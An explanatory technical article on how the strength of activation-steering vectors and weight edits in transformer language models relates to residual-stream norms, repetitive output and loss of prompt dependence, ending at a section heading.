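# How strong an intervention on a language model's weights or activations can be before its output becomes repetitive and ignores the prompt

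## What is changed in the model, and what the strength of the change means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are fixed by training, and its activations, which it computes afresh for each input. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by altering the weights or by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They do this to make a model less sycophantic, to suppress or induce refusals, to correct a fact, or to find out what some part of the network does. Every such intervention has a strength, a number α that multiplies the change. If α is too low, the output doesn't visibly change. The intended effect appears over some middle range, and above that range the model repeats itself and its answers no longer relate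 to the prompt.

### How a transformer produces the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. An embedding table first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. That vector is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each adds to the stream twice. The first addition comes from attention, which forms a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions and is the only way those positions can influence a later one. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

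In their survey of ways to locate and change the parts of a model, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write these updates as plain sums and leave normalisation out, a common simplification in interpretability work. For strong interventions it is a costly one. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, keep the normalisation in, and their version of one layer is:

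h_mid = h + Attention(LN(h))

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(LN(h_mid))

LN stands for a normalisation layer, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the next computation. One type, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Another, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean first. Attention and the feed-forward network therefore receive the direction of the residual stream but almost no information about its length. The stream itself keeps its length because the layer rescales only the copy that enters the next computation.

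After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits y into probabilities, p(z) = exp(y_z) / Σ exp(y_z′), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a bad token becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

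### Steering vectors, weight differences and rank-one edits

A steering vector v is a fixed direction that a program adds to a model's activations at run time, changing the activation h at a chosen layer to h + αv. It is usually computed by recording the residual stream at that layer for texts that show a trait and texts that do not, then subtracting the second average from the first: v = μ₊ − μ₋. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a language model write 500 texts expressing a concept such as joy or evil and used another 500 that did not target the concept, averaging the activations over the tokens of each text. Contrastive activation addition, the variant that Raj (2026) examines in *How Far Can You Steer?*, builds v from matched pairs, each with one question and two opposed answers. The direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that decomposes activations into more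 interpretable features. In every case, the program adds v to the activations in the same way.

Changes to the weights usually start from fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives a weight difference ΔW. Adding αΔW to the original weights applies the change at a strength set by α. The result is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1, while α = 2 gives weights that no training run produced. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by training ΔW as a product BA of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension r is the rank. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a full difference has 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA update of rank 8 has about 66,000, and a steering vector has 4,096.

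When r = 1, the product is a single column u times a single row k. This weight change, called a rank-one edit, adds a multiple of the fixed direction u to the output, and the size of that multiple depends on how well the input matches the key k. ROME, a method for rewriting single facts in a model, makes edits of this form.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put all of these into one formula. A linear layer turns its input h into Wh + b, where b is a constant vector, the bias. Scale a change to both parts by α and the layer computes (W + αΔW)h + (b + αΔb) instead. The difference between the two outputs is

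Δh = α(ΔW h + Δb)

and each intervention is a special case of it.

| Intervention | What it adds to the output | Depends on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | α Δb | No |
| Full weight difference | α(ΔW h + Δb) | Yes |
| LoRA update | α BA h | Yes, within r directions |
| Rank-one edit | α u (k·h) | Only in amount; the direction is always u |

Steering adds the same vector to the activations at every token where it is applied, so the size of the intervention, α times the length of v, is known in advance. A rank-one weight edit changes the layer's output in proportion to the input's dot product with k, and adds nothing when the input is perpendicular to k. Its size therefore has to be measured by running inputs through the edited layer, and the result will differ between ordinary text and the prompts that the edit targets.

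The formula is exact only at the layer where the change enters. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of intervention on the feed-forward network and finds that they largely agree to first order, that is, for changes small enough that squared terms don't matter. One exception is a change to the network's last matrix, which nothing added before the network can reproduce. An adjustment added after the network can, but in general only if it varies with the input, which a fixed vector does not. The squared terms also grow faster than the linear ones as α rises, so a vector and a weight difference that behave alike at low strength could still fail in different ways at high strength. Experiments give a better reason to treat the two together. Xu and colleagues varied α for vectors, LoRA updates and larger weight changes on Gemma-2-9B and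 Qwen-2.5-7B, two open models from Google and Alibaba. The curves had similar shapes, with the ability to give valid answers highest near α = 0 and declining on both sides.

### Why α alone says little

Steering with α = 200 in one paper is not necessarily a stronger intervention than steering with α = 10 in another, partly because the vectors may differ in length. For example, to identify the tokens that dominate under strong steering, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used α = 200 for raw difference vectors and α = 2,000 for normalised ones.

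The typical length of the residual stream also differs between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured it at one layer in each of three models before choosing which strengths to try. Their vectors all had length 1, so α is the length of what was added. The percentages below are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Typical length of the residual stream | Strengths tried | Largest strength, as a share of that length | α = 10, as a share of that length |
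|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | up to ±1,000 | 63% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | up to ±400 | 52% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | up to ±10 | 29% | 29% |

An addition that is very small relative to the residual stream's norm in Qwen is close to a third of the norm in Llama. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends abandoning raw units because the norm grows with model size. That may hold within a family of models, but the largest of these three models has by far the smallest norm, so the norm has to be measured rather than inferred from parameter count.

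One measurement per model is not enough, because the length of the activations changes with depth and can change between positions at a single layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an average length of 1,577 over the prompt tokens and about 840 over the generated tokens, so α = 1,000 is a 63% addition on the prompt and a 119% addition on the generated text. How much the length varies between texts also depends on the architecture. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports fairly uniform lengths in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, and much larger variation across most layers of Gemma.

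The simplest remedy is to state the size of the addition relative to the residual stream. Raj defines

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector as added and r is the average length of the unmodified residual stream at that layer. This leaves the intervention alone and only changes how one reports it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) builds the ratio into the intervention, by multiplying a unit-length vector by α times the length of the current activation. A setting of 0.3 then means a 30% addition at every token, layer and model. The two conventions part company wherever lengths vary a lot, as in Gemma, because an average ratio of 0.3 can hide some tokens at 0.1 and others at 0.9.

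Another possible yardstick is the size of the differences that occur naturally in the model. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that handles images and text, reports residual streams of length 244 to 391 at the steered layers and difference vectors of length 33 to 59. An addition as long as the whole stream would be about seven times as long as the difference vectors, and the paper predicts that it would produce degenerate text but does not test this. There is evidence that such multiples are a poor guide to breakage. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found steering vectors that shifted the model toward the intended answer at 77 times the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times in a Llama model, while vectors scaled down to the natural size did almost nothing. The comparison is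 loose, because Shih and colleagues chose settings for their strong effect and scored a target answer, whereas the prediction in *FearCaut-Qwen* concerns open-ended text.

### Measuring strength by its effect on the output

Two directions of equal relative size can damage the output by different amounts, because relative size measures the change made to the model rather than its effect on the output. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared three feature directions, applied together, with random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the feature directions and in 6 of 2,400 with the random ones. A measure taken from the model's predictions is more useful for comparing different kinds of intervention, especially a vector with a weight edit.

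The cross-entropy of a model on a text is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy increase is this figure for the modified model minus the same figure for the original:

ΔCE(α) = CE(modified) − CE(original)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues estimate cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy. If cross-entropy is measured in natural logarithms, an increase of 0.1 multiplies perplexity by about 1.11.

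Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the modified model with the original directly, without asking which token came next. At one position, with p for the original probabilities and q for the modified ones,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log(p(z) / q(z))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary; an average over many positions gives one figure for the intervention. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the original model gives one token 90% and another 10%. An intervention that moves this to 80 and 20 has a divergence of about 0.04, and one that moves it to 50 and 50 has a divergence of about 0.37. Raj uses KL divergence to make controls fair, comparing steering vectors with other directions that disturb off-target predictions equally.

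On text generated by the original model, the expected increase in cross-entropy equals the KL divergence. On human text, the two can differ. Fine-tuning may lower the cross-entropy, making ΔCE negative, but the KL divergence is positive whenever any prediction has changed. Neither measure distinguishes damage from the intended effect. A model steered towards joy will predict neutral prose worse than before, even if everything it writes is fluent. Both measures are also averages, so a rank-one edit whose key rarely matches can leave them near zero and still ruin the answers to the few prompts it affects.

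### Repetition and context loss

Xu and colleagues illustrate the failure with a prompt that asks for a short restaurant review. Their example of an incoherent answer, invented to explain a definition, is "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". It has the typical features of degenerate output, which is text made of repeated tokens or phrases, stray symbols or near-empty answers. Their example of an off-topic answer is an offer of a Python script that collects restaurant data. This answer is readable but irrelevant to the request. Irrelevance becomes context loss when the output no longer depends on what the prompt says.

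Outputs vary in how much they repeat themselves and how much they ignore the prompt. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features of Qwen3-1.7B at once, recipes and instructions for changing a tyre kept their sentence structure but had placeholder tokens in place of content, and an explanation of how a car engine works went into a loop. In some of the models that Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered, a hyphen or a full stop became the most probable next token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated into punctuation. At α = 200, steering towards joy put words like "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens. A list of such words is repetitive and doesn't answer the question. As α grows without limit, the next-token probabilities become the same for every prompt.

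## Why too much strength makes a model repeat itself and ignore the prompt

Very strong steering makes a transformer ignore the prompt because its normalisation layers keep only the direction of the residual stream, and a large enough αv determines that direction by itself. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for transformers in the limit of large α. For lower strengths, they solve a much simpler model exactly and use it to explain why a few words take over the output. The simpler model leaves out normalisation, so its predictions are wrong at the largest strengths.

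### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model learns from artificial data in which a concept is a set of tokens. The vocabulary divides into non-overlapping sets of equal size, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Every context (the text before the next token) contains tokens from only one set, so "aab" is a lowercase context. A token z follows a context from its own set with probability a_z, and a context from any other set with a smaller probability b_z.

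The model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. It has no layers, attention or normalisation. Training can set the stored vectors to any values, which is why researchers call this an unconstrained features model. The steering vector v is again a difference of averages, here the average stored vector for some target-concept contexts minus the average for an equal number of other contexts. Steering adds αv to h, so the logits become W(h + αv).

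Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. When they trained such a model, its loss came within about 0.0001 of the theoretical minimum, so the assumption is reasonable in the simplified setting. They argue that it also suits real language models, because these memorise much of their training data. This argument is less convincing, since most prompts people write never appeared in that data. They concede that their simplified data are unrealistic too, because real contexts mix several concepts and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words.

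### Why most probabilities rise and then fall

What steering does to a token depends on its log-odds M(z). This is the average of log p(z | c) over the contexts c that express the target concept, minus the same average over the other contexts used to build v. A positive M means that the token is more likely when the concept is present. Because the logits are linear in h, adding αv raises the logit of z by αM(z), apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels in the softmax. The steered probability is therefore

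p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′ | c) · exp(αM(z′))

and its slope is

dp_α(z | c)/dα = p_α(z | c) · (M(z) − m(α))

where m(α) is the average log-odds under the steered probabilities. A token gains probability while its log-odds are above this average and loses probability once they are below it. The average itself climbs with α, because steering moves probability towards tokens with higher log-odds. (Its slope is the variance of M, which cannot be negative.) So the average overtakes one token after another, and each token's probability peaks at the strength where that happens. The average never overtakes the tokens with the highest log-odds in the vocabulary, and these end up with all the probability.

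A small invented example has three possible next tokens.

| α | "the" (M = 0) | "smile" (M = 1) | "joy" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

"Smile" belongs to the target concept, and its probability more than triples, peaking near α = 2.25, and then falls. The combined probability of the two concept words keeps rising, from 0.10 at the start to 0.57 at α = 2 and over 0.99 at α = 5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability of a target concept always rises with α, along a roughly S-shaped curve. A measure of how often the concept appears would therefore keep improving while the vocabulary shrinks to one word. The useful strengths in this example are around α = 2, where the concept is already likely and several words still share the probability.

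Tokens outside the target concept have log-odds of zero or less in the simplified model, so they all peak before any target token does. An unrelated concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds in the vocabulary falls to zero probability in both directions. (The paper's commentary describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero.)

The strength at which a token peaks also depends on the prompt, because the starting probabilities differ. If "joy" started at 0.10 and "the" at 0.81 for another prompt, α = 2 would already raise "joy" to 0.79. A strength that is mild for one prompt can therefore be excessive for another.

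### What steering costs in cross-entropy

For small strengths, the theory gives a cross-entropy increase of

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ α² Σ_j π_j Var_j(M)

where π_j is the share of the training data with context j, and Var_j(M) is the variance of the log-odds over the tokens that the unsteered model predicts there. No term is linear in α because a perfectly trained model sits at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. In the three-token example, the increase is 0.0006 at α = 0.1 and 0.0025 at α = 0.2.

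Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This follows for the simplified model on its own training data. But a real model's loss is not exactly at a minimum for any particular text, so steering it slightly in one direction could lower the loss a little.

At large strengths, the simplified model's cross-entropy rises linearly, by about 1.9 per unit of α in the example, as the tokens that actually come next become less probable. In real models, the cross-entropy levels off because they normalise the residual stream before computing the logits.

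### Why the prompt disappears

Suppose that a program adds αv to the residual stream of a transformer at layer ℓ, at every position. Each later layer adds to the stream without replacing it (engineers call this a skip connection), so αv is still part of the sum at the end:

h_final = h + αv + R(α)

Here h is the unsteered stream at layer ℓ, and R(α) is everything that the attention and feed-forward steps add from there on.

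R(α) changes with α, since the later layers respond to the steered stream, but it can't grow without limit, because those layers read only normalised vectors. For a vector x with d entries, RMSNorm gives

LN(x) = √d · (x / ‖x‖) ⊙ γ

where γ holds the learned constants and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The result is never longer than √d times the largest constant. Attention applies a linear transformation to such vectors and averages them with weights that sum to one, which gives its output a maximum length too. The feed-forward network is a continuous function of a bounded input, so the same holds for its output. With a finite number of layers, R(α) stays below some fixed size however large α becomes.

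Normalisation also ignores a common factor, so dividing the final stream by a positive α changes nothing:

LN(h + αv + R(α)) = LN(v + (h + R(α))/α)

The sum h + R(α) is bounded, so the fraction shrinks to zero as α grows. The logits approach

y(α) → LN(v)Wᵀ

where W is now the transformer's final matrix. For large negative strengths they approach LN(−v)Wᵀ. The prompt could influence the result only through h and R(α), and neither appears in the limit. The cross-entropy levels off because the model ends up with one fixed set of probabilities, all above zero, whose average error on a given text is a fixed number.

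The proof requires v to be non-zero at every position. If the model uses LayerNorm, v must also remain non-zero after the mean of its entries is subtracted. The proof also requires the model to normalise the input to each attention and feed-forward step, as well as the final stream. The result does not cover methods that shrink the steered stream back to its original length, because αv then no longer outgrows R(α).

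Steering only the last position leads to the same limit for the next token. Attention still brings in information from the unsteered prompt, but only a bounded amount. If steering stops after the prompt, the limit applies to the first generated token but not to later ones, whose own streams contain no αv.

The proof does not give the strength at which a particular model comes close to the limit. That depends on the length of αv compared with h + R(α), and the later layers of a large model can make R(α) large. The prompt may lose most of its influence before the logits get near LN(v)Wᵀ, because once αv is much longer than h, every later layer receives almost the same input for every prompt. R(α) then also becomes almost the same for all prompts, unless those layers amplify the small differences that remain. Quality usually falls even earlier, as the stream leaves the range of activations on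 which the later layers were trained.

The argument extends to some weight edits, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove it only for added vectors. Suppose a model adds each feed-forward network's output directly to the residual stream. A rank-one edit to the last matrix of one such network then adds αu(k·x) to the stream, where x is the matrix's input and does not depend on α. As α grows, the logits approach LN(u)Wᵀ if k·x is positive and LN(−u)Wᵀ if it is negative, so the prompt affects the limit only through the sign of k·x. Adding a full weight difference ΔW, scaled by α, to the same matrix adds αΔWx to the stream instead. The direction of that vector varies with x, so different prompts can still lead to different outputs in the limit.

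### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in W are joy (2, 0), Paris (0, 2) and Rome (0, −2). The stream is at (0, 3) after a prompt for the capital of France and at (0, −3) after a prompt for the capital of Italy. The steering vector is v = (1, 0), and no layers follow the point where it is added. The learned constants of RMSNorm are all 1, so it scales every vector to length √2.

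At α = 3, the state for the French question is (3, 3), which RMSNorm turns into (1, 1). The logits are 2 for joy, 2 for Paris and −2 for Rome, and the softmax gives joy and Paris 0.50 each. The same calculation at other strengths gives these probabilities:

| α | Paris, French question | Paris, Italian question | Joy, either question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.004 | 0.14 |
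| 3 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| no limit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

Without steering, changing the question raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.003 to 0.94. At α = 30, the same change raises it only from 0.04 to 0.07, so someone who saw only the answers would need many samples to tell which question the model had received.

Without normalisation, a large enough α would still make joy the most likely answer to the French question, since its logit would be 2α, against 6 for Paris and −6 for Rome. But Paris would remain about 163,000 times as likely as Rome at every strength, so the prompt would still affect the rare answers other than joy. Normalisation removes that effect. It also prevents the probability of joy from approaching 1, since no logit here can exceed 2√2. How repetitive a real model's output becomes at the limit therefore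 depends on how strongly LN(v)Wᵀ favours its top tokens.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on three sizes of GPT-2, three of Qwen 3 and two of Gemma 3, along with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and a one-layer GPT they trained themselves. The models range from 9 million to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they steered twelve concepts, usually at a middle layer.

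One experiment traced the eight most probable next tokens at steering strength α = 200 back to α = 0. Most had peaked in probability at a lower strength and were already declining, while a few were still rising. The same pattern appeared when only the last token was steered, and when the steering vector was built from ten texts on each side instead of 500. Each plot follows a single prompt, so the plots show the shape of the curves better than how far the peaks move between prompts.

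The tokens that dominated at α = 200 mostly matched the concept being steered towards. They included "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly" for evil, "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics, and "you", "brilliant" and "impeccable" for sycophancy. Some matches were looser, such as "thieves" and "truth" for lying and "religious" for optimism. At early layers, the dominant tokens were less often related to the concept.

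The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate. Tokens with extreme log-odds dominated when the vector was added at the final layer, but generally not when it was added at an intermediate layer. This fits the derivation, because only normalisation and the final matrix follow the last layer, whereas adding the vector at an intermediate layer also changes R(α), which the simplified model omits.

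To measure the concept as a whole, another model, Gemma 3 12B, checked for it in 32 sampled answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength. The curves of score against strength were mostly S-shaped, but less regular for difficult concepts such as lying, for early layers and for Llama 2. Gemma counted any word linked to the concept, even in a meaningless sentence, so unusable text could still score high.

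In some cases the concept became less frequent over a range of strengths before it returned. One cause was that the output collapsed into hyphens and full stops for certain layers and concepts. Such a drop is impossible in the simplified theory, where the total for the target concept can only rise. It is consistent with the transformer result, which describes only the limit and doesn't require the top tokens of LN(v)Wᵀ to be words for the concept.

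Another dip came from the judge's mistakes. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, moderate strengths produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil, so evil appeared to peak early and then decline. Giving the judge a stricter instruction with counterexamples removed most of this effect.

The cross-entropy results were the most consistent. In every model, cross-entropy rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. Steering gives no useful control once the curve is flat, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest searching for a working strength only below the point where the output clearly degenerates. Steering towards evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%.

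### How repetition feeds on itself

If the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the context, that alone makes the output repetitive. A program that always takes the most probable token prints the same one forever, and a program that samples repeats the few most probable tokens in random order. The model's earlier output has no effect on what comes next, because it is part of the context too. With a weaker intervention, the earlier output still affects the probabilities, and each repeated word can make the next repetition more likely.

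Unsteered language models also repeat themselves. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* drew attention to how always choosing the most likely continuation can trap a model in a loop. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how the loop builds up. They trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it contexts that repeated one sentence up to 100 times. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of randomly chosen tokens, and compared each token's probability in the repeats with its probability in the first occurrence.

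When a sentence had appeared once before, more than 90% of its tokens became more probable. For example, the model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. The probabilities almost always rose with each further repetition until they levelled off. They rose faster and higher for sentences that were likely from the start than for strings of random tokens. Xu, Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to lower a sentence's probability each time it recurred. This reduced the loops without worsening perplexity, which is good evidence that the preference for copying helps cause them.

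*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that even one token shared between otherwise different contexts, rather than a whole repeated sentence, is enough to set off the reinforcement of repetition. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that the effect was stronger for short sequences than for long ones. It was also strong when the program always took the most probable token and much weaker when it sampled at random.

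Induction heads, a type of attention head described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), probably cause part of the repetition. If the context contains token A followed by token B, and A occurs again, an induction head raises the probability of B. This helps the model copy a name or continue a pattern. But once a text contains "happiness happiness", the head raises the probability of another "happiness", because that is the token that followed "happiness" last time.

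These heads contribute to repetition, but disabling them does not reliably stop it. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), switching off the 3% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour, just as a repetition began, sharply reduced the repeated text. Switching off more of them brought repetition back.

Individual neurons in the feed-forward networks also respond to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that these neurons peak at the same layers as induction heads in Gemma-2B, but found no strong alignment in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) went further in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, where they argued that induction heads drown out all other heads during a loop. Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025. A 2026 survey,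 *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, still presents the theory, which needs independent support.

Once a loop starts, the way transformers encode word order helps keep it going. *LoopGuard* (2026) analyses models with rotary position embeddings, which make the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them rather than their absolute positions. In a loop of P tokens, the internal vectors at each position are nearly the same as those P positions earlier. The distances between tokens are also the same, so attention gives nearly the same result and the same token follows. Each pass also adds another copy of the repeated text to the context.

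Researchers disagree about why models tend to repeat themselves. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and in the output, and reduced loops by making the model ignore some repeated words during training. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) objects that such experiments require training new models, so they cover only a few models and a single training recipe. The answer matters little for steering a finished model, which has the tendency either way.

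### Repetition in steered models

Steering could start such a loop by making the first few occurrences of a word likely. Suppose each earlier occurrence adds 1 to the word's logit, up to a maximum of 6. Without steering, a word with probability 0.0005 appears about once in 2,000 tokens, and one occurrence raises its probability only to 0.0014. If steering lifts the word's probability to 0.05, it appears about once in 20 tokens. One occurrence then raises the probability to 0.13, two to 0.28, three to 0.51 and six to 0.96. A strength far below the limit could therefore be enough, because the vector only has to start the loop.

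*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) provides evidence consistent with this. It compared weak steering with steering ten times as strong. At the higher strength, the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 produced repeated words such as "contentment contentment". The text's perplexity, measured by a separate, unsteered language model, fell from 39.8 to 25.1 for the base model and from 60.5 to 19.6 for the instruction-tuned version. The repeated words were therefore easy for an ordinary model to predict, as they should be if repetition reinforces itself. This does not prove that reinforcement caused the loops, because the steering vector alone could have made "contentment" the top token at every step.

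High strength does not always cause loops. In the same study, GPT-2 remained coherent at the higher strength, although its perplexity rose from 29.8 to 52.1. Other models produced incoherent text with high perplexity, sometimes with words from other languages.

Some directions seem to encode repetition. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used sparse autoencoders to search for them in GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They amplified one feature at a time to 1.5–2 times its original activation, a range chosen to avoid general collapse. Some features made the output repetitive, while others amplified at the same setting did not. That comparison is partly circular, because they classed a feature as a repetition feature if amplifying it gave a high repetition score. Their finding that turning these features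 down reduces repetition is stronger evidence. A vector meant for another purpose could overlap with such a direction and cause loops at a modest strength, but these experiments do not test that.

The effect of a steering vector may also build up as the text grows. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) points out that ordinary steering changes the stored keys and values through which later tokens read earlier ones. Each new token therefore receives the effect of past steering through attention, and then the vector is added to it again. The paper argues that these small changes can compound into excessive steering, and it modifies the stored values once instead. Normalisation limits the compounding, but a strength that looks safe over the first ten tokens could still fail over several hundred.

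Self-reinforcement is unlikely to explain all repetition under steering. Random sampling weakens it considerably in unmodified models, but *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that sampling at temperature 0.7 had no consistent effect on degenerate output from steered models. This suggests that the vector sometimes sustains the failure itself. Switching the vector off after a loop has formed would separate the two causes, because the loop would continue only if the repeated text in the context is enough to maintain it.

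## Why quality falls before that limit, and what moves the breaking point

Steered text usually becomes unusable at strengths far below the one at which the prompt stops affecting the output. The common explanation is that a model's later layers were trained to process the activations that ordinary text produces, and a long enough steering vector moves the activation outside the region these occupy, called the activation manifold. This is plausible but imprecise, because it doesn't specify how far the activation can move before quality falls, or whether the vector's direction matters as much as its length.

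### Measuring the effect and the damage separately

Xu and colleagues, who gave the explanation a mathematical form in *Why Steering Works*, start from a measurement problem. If a judge rates finished answers, a garbled answer gets a low score for the intended trait even when the vector has made the model favour that trait. They therefore compute how probable the model finds two prewritten answers to the same question, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. Let L₊ be the negative log-probability of the first answer and L₋ that of the second. Then

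preference log-odds = L₋ − L₊

utility log-odds = log(P / (1 − P)), where P = exp(−L₊) + exp(−L₋)

Preference measures which of the two answers the model is more likely to give, and utility measures the total probability of the pair. The formulas follow from the assumption that each answer's probability is the chance that the model produces a valid answer multiplied by the chance that a valid answer takes that side. Dividing one answer's probability by the other's cancels the chance of a valid answer. Adding the two probabilities leaves only that chance, because the chances of the two sides sum to one.

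Suppose L₊ is 1 and L₋ is 2 without steering, so the preference is 1 and the utility is about 0. If steering raises the losses to 1.5 and 4, the preference rises to 2.5 and the utility falls to about −1.1. The answer that shows the trait is now more likely relative to the other answer, but both are less likely than they were without steering.

Utility in this sense is narrower than quality because it counts only two answers, so a model that switches to a different good answer loses utility. The exact wording of a long answer has a tiny probability, so Xu and colleagues allow the average loss per token in place of the total. That makes long answers comparable, but P is then no longer the probability of anything. The most important gap is that the measure can't detect repetition. The model scores each token based on the prewritten text before it, never on its own output, so it can't fall into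 a loop. A strength that looks safe on this measure could still cause loops when the model writes freely.

### The validity formula

Xu and colleagues assume that ordinary inputs nearly always produce activations close to the manifold, and that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from it. They call this reliability validity, a number between 0 and 1. Its average over ordinary inputs, at steering strength α, is

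D(α) = (1 + (α − α₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊) for α ≥ 0

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₋)² / L₋)^(−p₋) for α < 0

Here L₊ and L₋ are new constants, unrelated to the losses above. Adding αv moves the activation along a straight line, which meets the manifold on the positive side at strength α₊, where validity is highest. L₊ sets how far the activation can go beyond that point before validity drops, and it should be larger for directions that run along the manifold than for those that cut across it. The exponent p₊ sets how steeply validity then falls. The constants for negative strengths have the same meanings but can take different values, so the formula can describe a model that breaks sooner in one direction than in the other.

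With α₊ = 1, L₊ = 4 and p₊ = 1, validity is 0.8 without steering, 1 at α = 1, 0.5 at α = 3 and 0.2 at α = 5. Increasing L₊ to 16 raises validity at α = 5 to 0.5. Increasing p₊ to 2 while keeping L₊ at 4 lowers it to 0.04.

The two measured quantities then become

preference log-odds = (gα + β) · D(α) + b

utility log-odds = β_u · D_u(α) + b_u

where D_u has the same form as D. The slope g depends on how well the steering vector lines up with the direction that encodes the preference, β is the preference already present in the unsteered activation, and b is a constant offset. The utility formula has no term like gα, because Xu and colleagues assume that a vector built for a trait is roughly perpendicular to whatever direction encodes the ability to answer. Utility can therefore change only through validity.

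This explains the three stages that Xu and colleagues saw in nearly all their preference curves. At low strengths D barely changes, so preference rises in a straight line with slope g. In the second stage validity starts to fall and the curve bends. At high strengths the curve flattens. Utility peaks near α = 0 and also levels off at high strengths. In some runs a slight push in one direction raised utility, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the unsteered activation was not quite at the best point. This is evidence that steering doesn't always make a model worse.

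The formula describes the third stage poorly. For large α, the preference term behaves like α^(1 − 2p), so it shrinks to zero if p is above ½ and keeps growing if p is below ½. The curve settles at a level other than b only if p is exactly ½. But as α grows without limit, a transformer's output probabilities approach one fixed set for v and generally another for −v, so its preference should settle at a different level in each direction. A value of p close to ½ can approximate this over the range that an experiment covers, but the formula is best read as a description of moderate strengths.

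### What an R² above 0.95 shows

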